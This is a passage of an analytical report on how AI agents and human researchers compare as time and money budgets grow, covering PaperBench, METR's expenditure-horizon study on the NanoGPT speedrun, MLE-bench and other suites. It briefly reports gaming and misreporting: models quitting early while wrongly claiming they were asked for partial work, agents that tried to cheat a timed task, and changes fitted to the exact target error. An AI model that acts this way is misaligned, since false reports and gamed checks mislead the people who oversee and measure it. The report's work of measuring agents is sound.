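A more basic problem is that Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one the agent can pick. Whenever an agent stops making progress, anyone can say it ran out of low apples, and no result could disprove this. The model's predictions about the starting point are easier to test. Researchers could start the same agent from two equally fast versions of a program, one improved only by people and the other partly by agents. If the model is right, the agent will make much smaller gains on the second.

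The model also leaves out ways people and agents affect each other. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can open up new small improvements for agents to find. Agents may also be slow for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as waiting for experiments.

### Early stopping, lost context and slow starts

An agent's curve can go flat even when the agent could still improve the work, and the simplest reason is that the agent stops working. In PaperBench's standard scaffold, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, writing that it was done or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Most of the time, the models incorrectly stated that their instructions asked for only a partial replication.

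When an agent stops early, the crossover can come much sooner. In the example with the crossover at 7.5 hours, an agent that quits after one hour stays at 0.16, and the person passes it after 3.6 hours. A reader who sees only the scores might conclude that the agent had reached the limit of its ability. Newer agents still stop early, and those in Kirgis and colleagues' study left part of their budgets unspent.

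Early stopping can't explain o1's long plateau, however, because the scaffold kept it working for the full 36 hours. Starace and colleagues think o1 was good at writing a lot of code quickly but failed to work out how to improve what it had written.

Lost context may have contributed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When o1 approached the limit, the scaffold deleted old messages and kept the instructions, so o1 could no longer consult its earlier reasoning and failures unless it had written them to a file. A person who spends a week on a replication usually remembers what went wrong on Monday. Starace and colleagues don't report testing whether a longer context or better notes would have raised o1's later scores, so how much this mattered is unknown.

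The slow human start delays the crossover but doesn't flatten the agent's curve. If the person in the example needed three hours instead of one before scoring anything, the crossover would move from 7.5 to 9.6 hours, and the agent's ceiling would still be 0.40.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so trying the remedies could help tell the explanations apart. If an agent stopped too soon, forcing it to continue should help. If it lost track of its work, a new agent that receives the code and a good summary of past attempts should make progress again. If it ran out of improvements it could find, neither remedy would help much, and only a more capable model or a person could make further progress. A scaffold that suits the model better could also help, as it did for GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench. More than one of these problems may have affected agents on PaperBench, and we can't tell from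 a single flat curve how much each contributed.

### Has the crossover moved since 2025?

Nobody appears to have repeated PaperBench's hour-by-hour comparison of humans and agents using a model from late 2025 or 2026. The evidence on newer agents is indirect, but most of it suggests that humans now take longer to overtake them.

In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 93.0 percent that Qwen reports for its model Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades code without running it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4 percent on Code-Dev, almost exactly its score on the code entries of the full version, so the two measures seem roughly comparable, at least on average. The best human attempts scored 72.4 percent on code after 48 hours, so the new model may write more complete code for these papers than the participants did.

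This comparison calls for caution because the 93.0 percent is the developer's own figure and the human score comes from only three papers. The original code for almost all of the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned from it. Above all, Code-Dev leaves out running the experiments and matching the results, where o1 did worst and where people may still gain most from a long time budget.

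Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that running experiments is still comparatively hard for agents. They gave seven frontier models 75 requests from researchers' real projects, along with the unfinished files and failed attempts that had accumulated by then. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on 66.2 percent of the tasks. For all seven models, designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest of seven stages of research. These results compare models with one another, so they don't show where people would be ahead.

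Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate how much human work an agent can replace when it optimises a program. For agents in March 2026, their post gives about one week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. They call the longer figure a very loose reading of the evidence. Either would be well beyond the 24 hours on PaperBench, but optimising a working program is a different job from replicating a paper.

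Anthropic's training-code task supports the same conclusion. Claude Mythos Preview far exceeded what a skilled person achieves in a working day, so if people overtake it at all on that task, they probably need more than a day to do it. However, Claude's own working time is unknown.

The apple-picking model shows why it is hard to tell whether a crossover has moved or disappeared. By the time a person catches up, the agent has usually picked almost everything within its reach, so the crossover comes at about −ln(1 − λ)/r_H hours. The table keeps the invented human rate of 0.05 per hour and changes only the agent's reach.

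| Share of improvements within the agent's reach | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 60% | 18 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |
| 95% | 60 hours |
| 100% | None |

A suite with eight-hour human attempts would show the agent ahead in every row. It wouldn't reveal whether people overtake the agent on the second day or never do. Making the agent faster would hardly change these numbers, because it would only reach the same ceiling sooner.

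Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the crossover persists for the most important work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI caused most of the acceleration. But human researchers were still in control, and much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

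If agents did better than people at every budget, Anthropic would have little reason besides safety to keep people in charge of that work. This is only an inference, since METR didn't run agents and people on the same timed tasks. Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents from 2026 still fall behind people at large budgets, but those budgets are measured in dollars rather than time.

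The human curve has probably moved too. PaperBench's participants could use the AI assistants of early 2025. Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. People often overestimate such gains, but even a much smaller gain would make the human curve steeper and move the crossover to a shorter time budget. A new comparison would have to specify which AI tools the human participants may use, and ideally include a group with none.

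It would also need long human attempts. If the crossover is now around a month of work, three attempts at each of four papers would take 12 months of full-time expert work, or about 1,920 hours. Continuing only the best attempt after the first week, as PaperBench did, would halve that to 960 hours but bring back the bias of the best-of-three rule.

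## What changes when the budget is counted in money instead of hours?

An agent and a person given a month each have different resources. The agent can run dozens of experiments at once on rented GPUs, while the person works eight hours a day and may have only one GPU. METR therefore proposes comparing them at equal cost. In a July 2026 trial, it estimated that the best agent was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300. That figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

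### What "equal time" leaves open

A research project uses clock time, human labour, model usage and experiment compute. Clock time is all the time from start to finish, including nights and waiting. Developers count model usage in tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. They count experiment compute in GPU-hours, so eight GPUs running for an hour use eight GPU-hours.

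These quantities can differ widely within one project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on neural network designs over about ten weeks. Around 90 percent of that time went on training runs or waiting for GPUs, so the agent was active for about one week. The project used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours, or 100 days on a single GPU. It also took one to two hours of human supervision a day while the project was active.

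Clock time is a poor measure of compute when an agent runs experiments in parallel. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 42 GPUs running continuously for that time. One agent was idle for about 22 hours of its first session because it had stopped to wait for a person's reply.

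If the budget is in money, the total cost of a project is

C = w × L + p × T + q × G

where L is the hours of human labour, T the number of tokens and G the number of GPU-hours, and w, p and q are their prices. Clock time doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose an agent wants to run eight experiments that each need one machine for an hour. On one machine they take eight hours, and on eight machines they take one hour, but the cost is the same. With a one-hour limit, the agent with eight machines would finish all of its experiments and the agent with one machine would finish only one.

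Agents that take about the same time can have very different costs. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested five agents on writing training tasks for language models. Each took between 41 and 48 minutes per attempt, but one usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, 0.184 and 0.177, although one cost 2.3 times as much as the other.

Token counts aren't a good substitute for money either. On the general office and computer tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much per attempt.

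Counting in money has its own problems, because the price of running the same agent can change. In *AutoDataBench*, one agent's bill came to $746.55 because a cache, which makes it cheaper to process the same text again, never switched on. With typical caching, the bill would have been $168.20. The curators reasonably used the corrected figure, but the original bill alone would have made the agent look over four times as expensive.

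The choice of unit doesn't always change the ranking. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models at equal time, number of experiments and number of output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The unit probably matters more when comparing agents with people, because a person's cost is almost all labour, while an agent's is almost all computing.

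### How to read an expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the amount of money at which a person and the agent achieve the same improvement. To find it, researchers plot improvement against money spent for both, beginning from the same starting point, and see where the two curves cross. Below that amount the agent achieves more for the same money, and above it the person does.

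If human progress has a constant price of c dollars for each 1 percent, a person who spends x dollars gains x/c percent. If g(x) is the agent's gain in percent, the horizon H is the amount for which

g(H) = H/c

Suppose an agent quickly gains 1 percent and then finds nothing more. If people need $2,500 for each 1 percent, they catch up at $2,500, so that is the agent's horizon. Once the agent has stopped improving, its horizon is its total gain multiplied by what people spend per 1 percent.

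The horizon, like any crossover, is too late a point to switch from the agent to a person. If the agent in this example spent $1,000 on its 1 percent, it saved $1,500 compared with human labour. METR also describes a measure of this saving, but considers the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

A horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent as the budget grows, which happens in METR's apple-picking model. METR says that if agents gave better value than people at every budget across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions, including those in several companies' safety frameworks.

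### The price of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, always on eight H100 GPUs. The model originally had 124 million parameters, and the clock stops when its prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. Each record builds on the training code of the one before. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

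To estimate how much time people put into this progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. These took 5 to 40 hours each and about 142 hours in total, for a combined improvement of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1 percent. But the model had underestimated the hours for the six records from the interviews, in one case guessing about 7 hours for work that took 40. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which raised the average to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

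The 95 percent interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. The price also leaves out some costs. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and he didn't assign that time to any record. Spread over his 18 records, it would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. The price also excludes the time of people who tried but never set a record.

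The human figure also leaves out GPU costs, which the agents' figure includes, but these were small compared with the cost of labour. The two contributors each spent about $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records, or roughly $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of labour. One of them told METR that a lack of ideas held him back, not a lack of compute.

### Six agents start from record 78

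METR gave six models the code from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and completes training in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model usage and GPUs over five days and run experiments on up to 32 GPUs at once. The scaffold repeatedly prompted the agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished too early. Agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR's own program controlled the timer and calculated the prediction error.

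Training times and errors vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that look better by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its code. If none were really faster and each measurement had a typical random error of 0.3 percent (an invented figure), the best would still look about 0.9 percent faster. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

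The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, disappeared in these reruns. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The expenditure horizon was $0 for the two older models, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person have both gained 1.32 percent (3,300/2,500). METR estimates that the person needs 22 hours of work for this. Opus 4.8 needed about 40 hours, if it spent its $10,000 evenly over the five days. The person therefore works fewer hours for the same money, but Opus 4.8 finishes in fewer days, because a full-time employee takes almost three days to work 22 hours.

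The speedrun's maintainer judged about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's good enough to include in the project. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where the time went. He rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target error, such as freezing part of the network just before the run reached it. Human records have to pass the same review, so a fair comparison would probably count only the acceptable gains, about 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 for each 1 percent, their horizons would then be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

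### When the price of human work changes the order

METR recalculated the horizons of its two best models using a lower and a higher price for human progress. Dividing each horizon by the price used to calculate it gives the agent's progress at that horizon.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | 0.16% | $120 | 0.12% |
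| $2,500 | $2,300 | 0.92% | $3,300 | 1.32% |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | 0.94% | $14,400 | 1.44% |

GPT-5.5 leads at $1,000, and Opus 4.8 leads at the two higher prices. METR describes the order of the models as "roughly preserved", although the order of these two reverses at one of the three prices. GPT-5.5's lead at $1,000 is only $40, or 0.04 percentage points of training time. That is too small to mean much, so it would be more accurate to call the models tied at that price.

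Even the larger lead comes from a single run of each model. On another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds, Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. That gap is 1.6 percent of the 3,290 steps they started from, or four times the 0.4-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at $2,500. The comparison is rough because agents make larger gains on that version, but it suggests that a repeat of METR's study could put GPT-5.5 ahead.

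METR expects the order to survive a change of price if all agents have the same elasticity, meaning that doubling the spending raises every agent's gain by the same proportion. In that case an agent's gain is g(x) = a × x^e, where e is the same for all agents and a is higher for better ones. Setting this equal to x/c gives

H = (a × c)^(1/(1 − e))

Opus 4.8's horizon is 0.75, 1.43 and 1.53 times GPT-5.5's, but this ratio should be the same in every row because dividing one agent's horizon by another's cancels out the price c. The two models' curves have different shapes, at least at low spending, and the assumption fails where the model with the longer horizon changes.

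The horizon lengths are even less stable. Cutting the human price by 60 percent, from $2,500 to $1,000, cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by 96 percent. METR argues that the gain at the horizon should be steadier than the horizon itself. This is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where Opus 4.8's gain rises only from 1.32 to 1.44 percent, but the gain grows elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500.

These prices are plausible. If each 1 percent takes 16 hours, a price of $1,000 means paying people about $63 an hour, and $10,000 means paying them $625. The upper price could also reflect four times as many hours at the original wage. Another reason the $14,400 horizon is less certain is that it exceeds the $10,000 limit for a run, so METR presumably assumed Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more after its money ran out.

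The scaffold could also have a large effect at the lowest price, $1,000 for each 1 percent a person gains. METR believes that its agents wasted experiments, and experiments made up 70–90 percent of most runs' costs. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent in total, which limits its horizon at this price to $1,500, more than ten times the reported $120. If it had made the same progress at a third of the cost, it would have gained 1.32 percent for $1,100, compared with 1.1 percent for a person, so its horizon would have been above $1,100. At $2,500 for each 1 percent, the limit is $3,750, so a cheaper scaffold would hardly change the result.

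### An early or a late record

The starting record affects how difficult the task is. The first 20 records mostly came from techniques that researchers had already published, according to METR's earlier analysis of the speedrun. A third of the later ones relied on new ideas. An agent that starts from an early record can therefore gain a lot by applying well-known methods, while one that starts from a late record has to find an improvement that dozens of people have missed.

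People also make faster progress when they start from an early record. METR estimates that before record 19, a 1 percent improvement cost only about $200 in labour, not counting the research behind the borrowed techniques. An agent that gained 10 percent at that stage and then stopped would have a horizon of $2,000, shorter than Opus 4.8's horizon for gaining about 1.3 percent from record 78. Comparing horizons from different starting points therefore requires knowing what an improvement costs in human labour at each one.

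Models may also remember the improvements that followed an early record. METR first had agents start from record 12, a November 2024 version that takes about five minutes to run. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5 never said it was remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR excluded these runs from its results. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after 78.

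But record 78 already contains work by agents, because METR found that four records in its history were credited to an AI system together with a person. *Aster* (2026) describes one of them, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how GPU code uses memory. The paper lists the gains of three of the four systems as 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent, which together are more than twice what Opus 4.8 found later. Under the apple-picking model, this earlier agent work makes Opus 4.8's horizon too short. We don't know by how much, partly because people helped with those records and nobody has published what they cost.

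Curators can also use many starting points. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has 19 tasks. In each, the agent starts with the code from one record and tries to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. The tasks cover a range of difficulty, but they test whether agents can repeat known progress, whereas METR wanted to know whether agents can add to it.

### What makes a good problem for this method

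METR lists eight criteria for choosing a problem and a starting point, and believes that the speedrun meets most of them.

| Criterion | How the NanoGPT speedrun does |
|---|---|
| The problem resembles frontier AI research | Partly. Large models have adopted its Muon method, but the speedrun's own model is tiny |
| The goal is a single clear measure | Yes, training time to a fixed error |
| Progress is regular | Yes. No record after number 19 gained more than 8 percent |
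| There are data on human effort | Two interviews and a model's estimates |
| Progress is cheap to check | Fairly. A run takes under two minutes, but noise makes many runs necessary |
| Agents haven't already done much of the work | Doubtful for record 78 |
| The agent doesn't know later improvements | Apparently true for record 78, false for record 12 |
| The developer hasn't trained the agent on the problem | Unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said |

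Two of these criteria conflict. A later starting point makes it less likely that the agent knows the answers but more likely that other agents have already found the easy gains. The range of suitable starting points shrinks as developers train models on more recent data and more people use agents on the speedrun.

METR also warns that every criterion except the first narrows the range of problems and may make agents look more useful than they are. Much frontier research has no single measure of success, and checking an idea for training a large model can cost millions of dollars. An agent can try hundreds of variations when each is cheap to check, as GPT-5.5 did, but it would have to choose a few good ones if each check were expensive.

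### Human-AI teams and newer models

The study compares people working without agents to agents working alone, although researchers commonly use AI as a tool. METR expects a person who uses an agent well to outperform both, because the person can hand over the work that the agent does cheaply. A low expenditure horizon therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit from AI assistance, but earlier research by METR and others found that people with AI help sometimes did worse than people without it.

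The models tested are also out of date. The news site The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric …* that the study doesn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol does substantially better than GPT-5.5 on its own version of the speedrun, which gives the agent one H100 GPU. But OpenAI doesn't compare the agent's cost with the cost of human work, so its test doesn't yield a horizon.

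Prime Intellect's August runs show a larger jump on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps, Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 and Fable 5 reached 2,726. Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the best human claim and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, but Fable 5 also worked for almost nine days, compared with three for Opus 4.8.

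It is hard to say whether Fable 5 was cheaper than people. Its best run used about 1,670 GPU-hours, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, not counting the model itself or the runs that Prime Intellect abandoned after a day. It cut the number of steps by 17 percent. At $2,500 for each 1 percent, the same reduction would have cost people about $43,000, far more than the agent. At the $200 that METR estimates for the speedrun's early records, it would have cost them about $3,400, less than the agent. Both prices come from the version of the speedrun that measures training time, so they may not apply here. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in any of the runs, only ingredients similar to published ones, and people have also made that kind of progress cheaply.

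## Do AI models change places with one another as the budget grows?

On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 swap places when the assumed price of human work changes, but each model was run only once, which is too little to show which is better. Models may also swap places when they get more hours, attempts or experiments. Researchers have reported several such reversals, but most come from too few runs to rule out chance. The clearest one, on PaperBench, happened when the scaffold changed and the time limit stayed the same.

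### More hours and more attempts on MLE-bench

In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE for 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and let it produce up to 5,000 candidate solutions instead of 500. Its medal rate rose from 8.7 to 11.8 percent. Every hour, they graded the solution AIDE had selected as its best. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and gained the rest slowly. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE's method of choosing its best solution is unreliable.

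The rise of 3.1 points isn't far outside the noise. In two other experiments with three runs per competition, the same agent's medal rate had standard errors of 1.0 and 2.0 points. GPT-4o is also the only model with a 100-hour result, so we don't know whether o1-preview would have gained more from the extra time. Even after 100 hours, GPT-4o stayed below the 16.9 percent that o1-preview reached in 24 hours.

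An agent can also use a larger budget to start again from nothing. Researchers measure the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them won a medal, the estimate for that competition is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. Chan and colleagues average the result over the 75 competitions. If one of 16 attempts won a medal, for example, pass@1 is about 6 percent, but pass@8 is 50 percent, because a random choice of eight attempts includes the successful one half the time.

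o1-preview's score rose from 16.9 percent with one attempt to 34.1 percent with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0 percent, about what o1-preview managed with one. With equal numbers of attempts, though, o1-preview stayed ahead, since six attempts roughly doubled both models' scores.

If o1-preview's chance of a medal on each attempt had been 16.9 percent in every competition, it would have won at least one medal in 77 percent of competitions after eight attempts (1 − 0.831⁸). The actual figure is less than half that. o1-preview apparently won its medals mostly in the same competitions each time, and more attempts seldom helped in the others.

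Models can change places as the budget grows if one gains more from repeated attempts than the other. Suppose model A always succeeds on 20 percent of tasks and never on the rest, while model B has a 10 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. A scores 20 percent however many attempts it gets. B scores 10 percent with one attempt, 19 percent with two and 27 percent with three, so it overtakes A on the third.

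### One long run or several short ones

Four attempts of 24 hours take almost as much computing time as one run of 100 hours, but they are different budgets. In the 100-hour run, an agent can build on its earlier work or train a model that needs 30 hours, but it can also spend all 100 hours on a bad idea. An agent that makes four attempts has four chances to start well, and it can finish within a day if the attempts run at the same time on four machines.

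GPT-4o seems to have done better with separate attempts than in the 100-hour run, where it scored 11.8 percent. Its pass@k score was 8.7 percent with one attempt and 17.0 percent with six. Each further attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so its score with four attempts must be at least 13.7 percent, the value on a straight line between those two scores.

Part of this advantage arises because pass@k counts a success if any attempt wins a medal, even if nobody could have known which one to submit. During the long run, AIDE had to choose a solution without seeing the hidden score. Unless someone can easily check every result, a fair comparison would require the agent to choose one of its four results before grading.

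A model that learns from its mistakes gains more from one long run, while a model with erratic results gains more from several short ones. Two such models could therefore swap ranks if a single 96-hour run were replaced by four 24-hour runs.

### A new scaffold reverses PaperBench's ranking

Starace and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 in two scaffolds, both with a limit of 12 hours per paper. BasicAgent lets a model end the task at any time. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to work in small pieces. The table gives average scores in percent over all 20 papers, with standard errors.

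| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | −4.9 |
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | +5.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads o1 by 7.8 points with the first scaffold and trails it by 8.3 with the second. Both differences are at least nine times their standard errors, so variation between runs can't explain the reversal.

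The time limit can't explain it either, because both scaffolds had the same limit. When Starace and colleagues raised o1's limit from 12 to 36 hours, the model's score rose by only 1.6 points, a seventh of its gain from the new scaffold.

That leaves the stopping rule and the prompts, which changed together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't often finish early in BasicAgent, so losing the option to stop should have made little difference to it. Its lower score probably comes from the prompts, which Starace and colleagues think suited OpenAI's models better.

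The stopping rule could have mattered more for o1, but its hourly scores suggest that the prompts were important too. On the four papers with human attempts, o1 earned most of its points in IterativeAgent within the first hour. Stopping early in BasicAgent would therefore have lowered its score only a little if it usually worked for an hour or two before quitting, but possibly a lot if it often quit within minutes. Starace and colleagues don't report how long it worked, so a score labelled "12 hours" may reflect much less working time.

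Two more experiments would separate the causes. One would keep BasicAgent's prompts and only forbid early stopping, and the other would use the new prompts but let the model stop early. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might beat o1's 24.4 percent in the first experiment. It would need another 3.4 points, which is a lot to expect from a rule that mainly affects models that stop early.

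Another option is to give each model the scaffold that suits it better. o1 then leads by 24.4 to 21.0 percent, a gap about three times the standard error of the difference. This comparison measures something different from a test in one common scaffold, and its result can change whenever someone writes a better scaffold for one of the models.

### Fast and slow starters over 100 steps

FML-bench, a 2026 suite, shows that agents can reach similar scores in different ways. Zou and colleagues compared six agents that all used GPT-5.4 but searched for improvements differently. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 steps per run. Scores measure improvement over the starting method, on most tasks as a share of the metric's full range. The average over the run uses the best validation score so far at each step, while the last two columns use separate test data.

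| Agent | How it searches | First improvement | Average over the run | Final score | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree of ideas, in four stages | Step 16.5 | 0.158 | 0.193 | 0.245 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it helps | Step 9.2 | 0.176 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| AIDE | Tree of solutions, with repairs | Step 10.6 | 0.161 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population of programs | Step 15.1 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.190 |
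| The AI Scientist v1 | List of separate ideas | Step 12.8 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances old and new branches | Step 15.6 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.180 |

The AI Scientist v2 takes the longest to find its first improvement but finishes level with Autoresearch, one of the fastest starters. AIDE is ahead of The AI Scientist v2 on average over the run but behind it at the end, as we would expect if The AI Scientist v2 overtook it late. However, the two comparisons use different data, so they don't prove that it did. Zou and colleagues compared final scores only at 100 steps, and they acknowledge that this fixed budget may affect the ranking.

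First place also depends on luck. The AI Scientist v2 leads because of one run out of 54, which scored 0.727 on a continual learning task. Its other two runs on that task averaged only 0.16. If the best run had scored like the others, the agent's score for the whole suite would have been about 0.183, behind Autoresearch.

The last column shows that agents with the same average score can differ when each gets several attempts. AIRA and The AI Scientist v1 both average 0.132, but AIRA leads by 0.180 to 0.149 when only the best of three runs counts. Its results vary more, like those of model B in the earlier example.

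Zou and colleagues also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, whose advantage depends on the budget by design. It works like Autoresearch for at least 50 steps, then starts exploring several directions once it stops making progress. The two would behave identically with a limit of 50 steps. With 100 steps, AdaptiveSearch scores 0.208 and Autoresearch 0.192, though a gap of this size could be partly luck.

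Short time limits are probably most misleading on tasks where improvements are rare. On the nine such tasks, runs that made more of their progress in the second half tended to finish higher, with a modest correlation of 0.24. On the other nine tasks, the correlation was practically zero.

In a separate test, Zou and colleagues kept Autoresearch as the scaffold and changed the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final results at 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best solutions earliest, while GPT-5.4 made its gains late. It is therefore plausible that Claude Opus 4.6 leads at a short limit and that GPT-5.4 would catch up with a longer one. Testing this would require the three models' scores at, say, 20 and 200 steps, because a model can reach its own best result early while still trailing the others.

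1GC-7RC has the same limitation at a much shorter budget. Each task has a fixed time limit, ranging from 40 to 120 minutes across tasks. The ranking therefore applies only to agents with at most two hours, and it can't show whether the order would hold after a day.

### ScienceFlow after four, 12 and 24 hours

According to its records, the ScienceFlow agent had won a medal in 35 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions within four hours and in 54 after 24 hours, counting a competition if any of three runs won a medal. A four-hour limit would therefore have missed about a third of its successes.

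*ScienceFlow* also compares the full agent with two reduced versions on the 22 Low competitions. One can't return to an earlier state of its work, and the other has no controller to stop unpromising jobs.

| Version | Medals after 12 hours | Medals after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Without returning to earlier states | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Without the controller | 69.7% | 69.7% |

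The order is the same at 24 hours as at 12. The two reduced versions gained nothing in the second 12 hours, and the full agent gained only two medals in 66 attempts. These are all versions of one agent running on one model, so the result is weak evidence about whether different models would keep their places.

In a single competition, a short time limit can create a gap between agents that disappears under a longer one. On a task about detecting eye disease, the full agent typically won its first medal after 5.2 hours, and the version without the controller after 8.1 hours. With a six-hour limit, usually only the full agent would have won a medal, but with 12 hours both would have.

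ScienceFlow scored higher than MLEvolve on the full suite, but it had twice as much time per competition, and some of its lead could come from the extra time. On the Low tier, where ScienceFlow's 12-hour score is available, MLEvolve leads by 80.3 to 77.3 percent with the same time. That lead is only about one standard error, and it doesn't show which system would be ahead at 12 hours on the harder competitions.

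The developers also tested choices within a run. They went back to seven points where ScienceFlow had decided whether to continue its current work or return to an earlier version, and tried each alternative for four hours. At one of these points, the agent's original choice lowered the score in all three short trials, so a four-hour test would have rejected it. But in the original run, the same choice led to a better result after 5.3 hours.

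The clearest change of leader in *ScienceFlow* is on SciModelingBench, a benchmark outside machine learning research. Agents search for promising designs, such as DNA sequences that bind to a certain protein. Five agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had two hours and between eight and 20 submissions per task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex led after 10 to 20 percent of the submissions. The ScienceFlow agent took the lead at 25 percent and kept it, finishing with 54.4 points out of 100, while Codex dropped to fourth with 50.4.

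Each agent made only one run per task, so we can't tell whether Codex would lead early again. The early part of the curve also covers very few submissions. On a task that allows eight submissions, 20 percent of the quota allows one and 25 percent allows two, so one good second submission can change the order. ScienceFlow's lead after that point is more convincing because it lasted through the remaining three quarters of the quota, but with only one run per task, it could still be luck.

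Measuring the budget in dollars instead of hours could also change the ranking of models. On one tabular competition, GLM-5.1 got the best result of four models after 24 hours, at a cost of $5.81, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close for $0.096. At a steady rate of spending, GLM-5.1 would have used $0.096 in about 24 minutes, and nobody has reported its score at that point.

### How to tell a crossing from noise

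If two agents are equally good at every budget, and researchers run both with a two-hour limit and then separately with a 24-hour limit, the lead will change by chance in about half of such studies. A change of leader is therefore weak evidence on its own that the better agent depends on the budget.

To show a real crossing, a study has to show that agent A is ahead at the short budget and that agent B is ahead at the long one. If the two agents' scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B from separate runs, the standard error of the difference is

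√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

As a rule of thumb, the lead should be at least twice this value at both budgets. If A leads by ten points after two hours and B leads by one point after 24 hours, the study shows that B caught up, but not that it overtook A.

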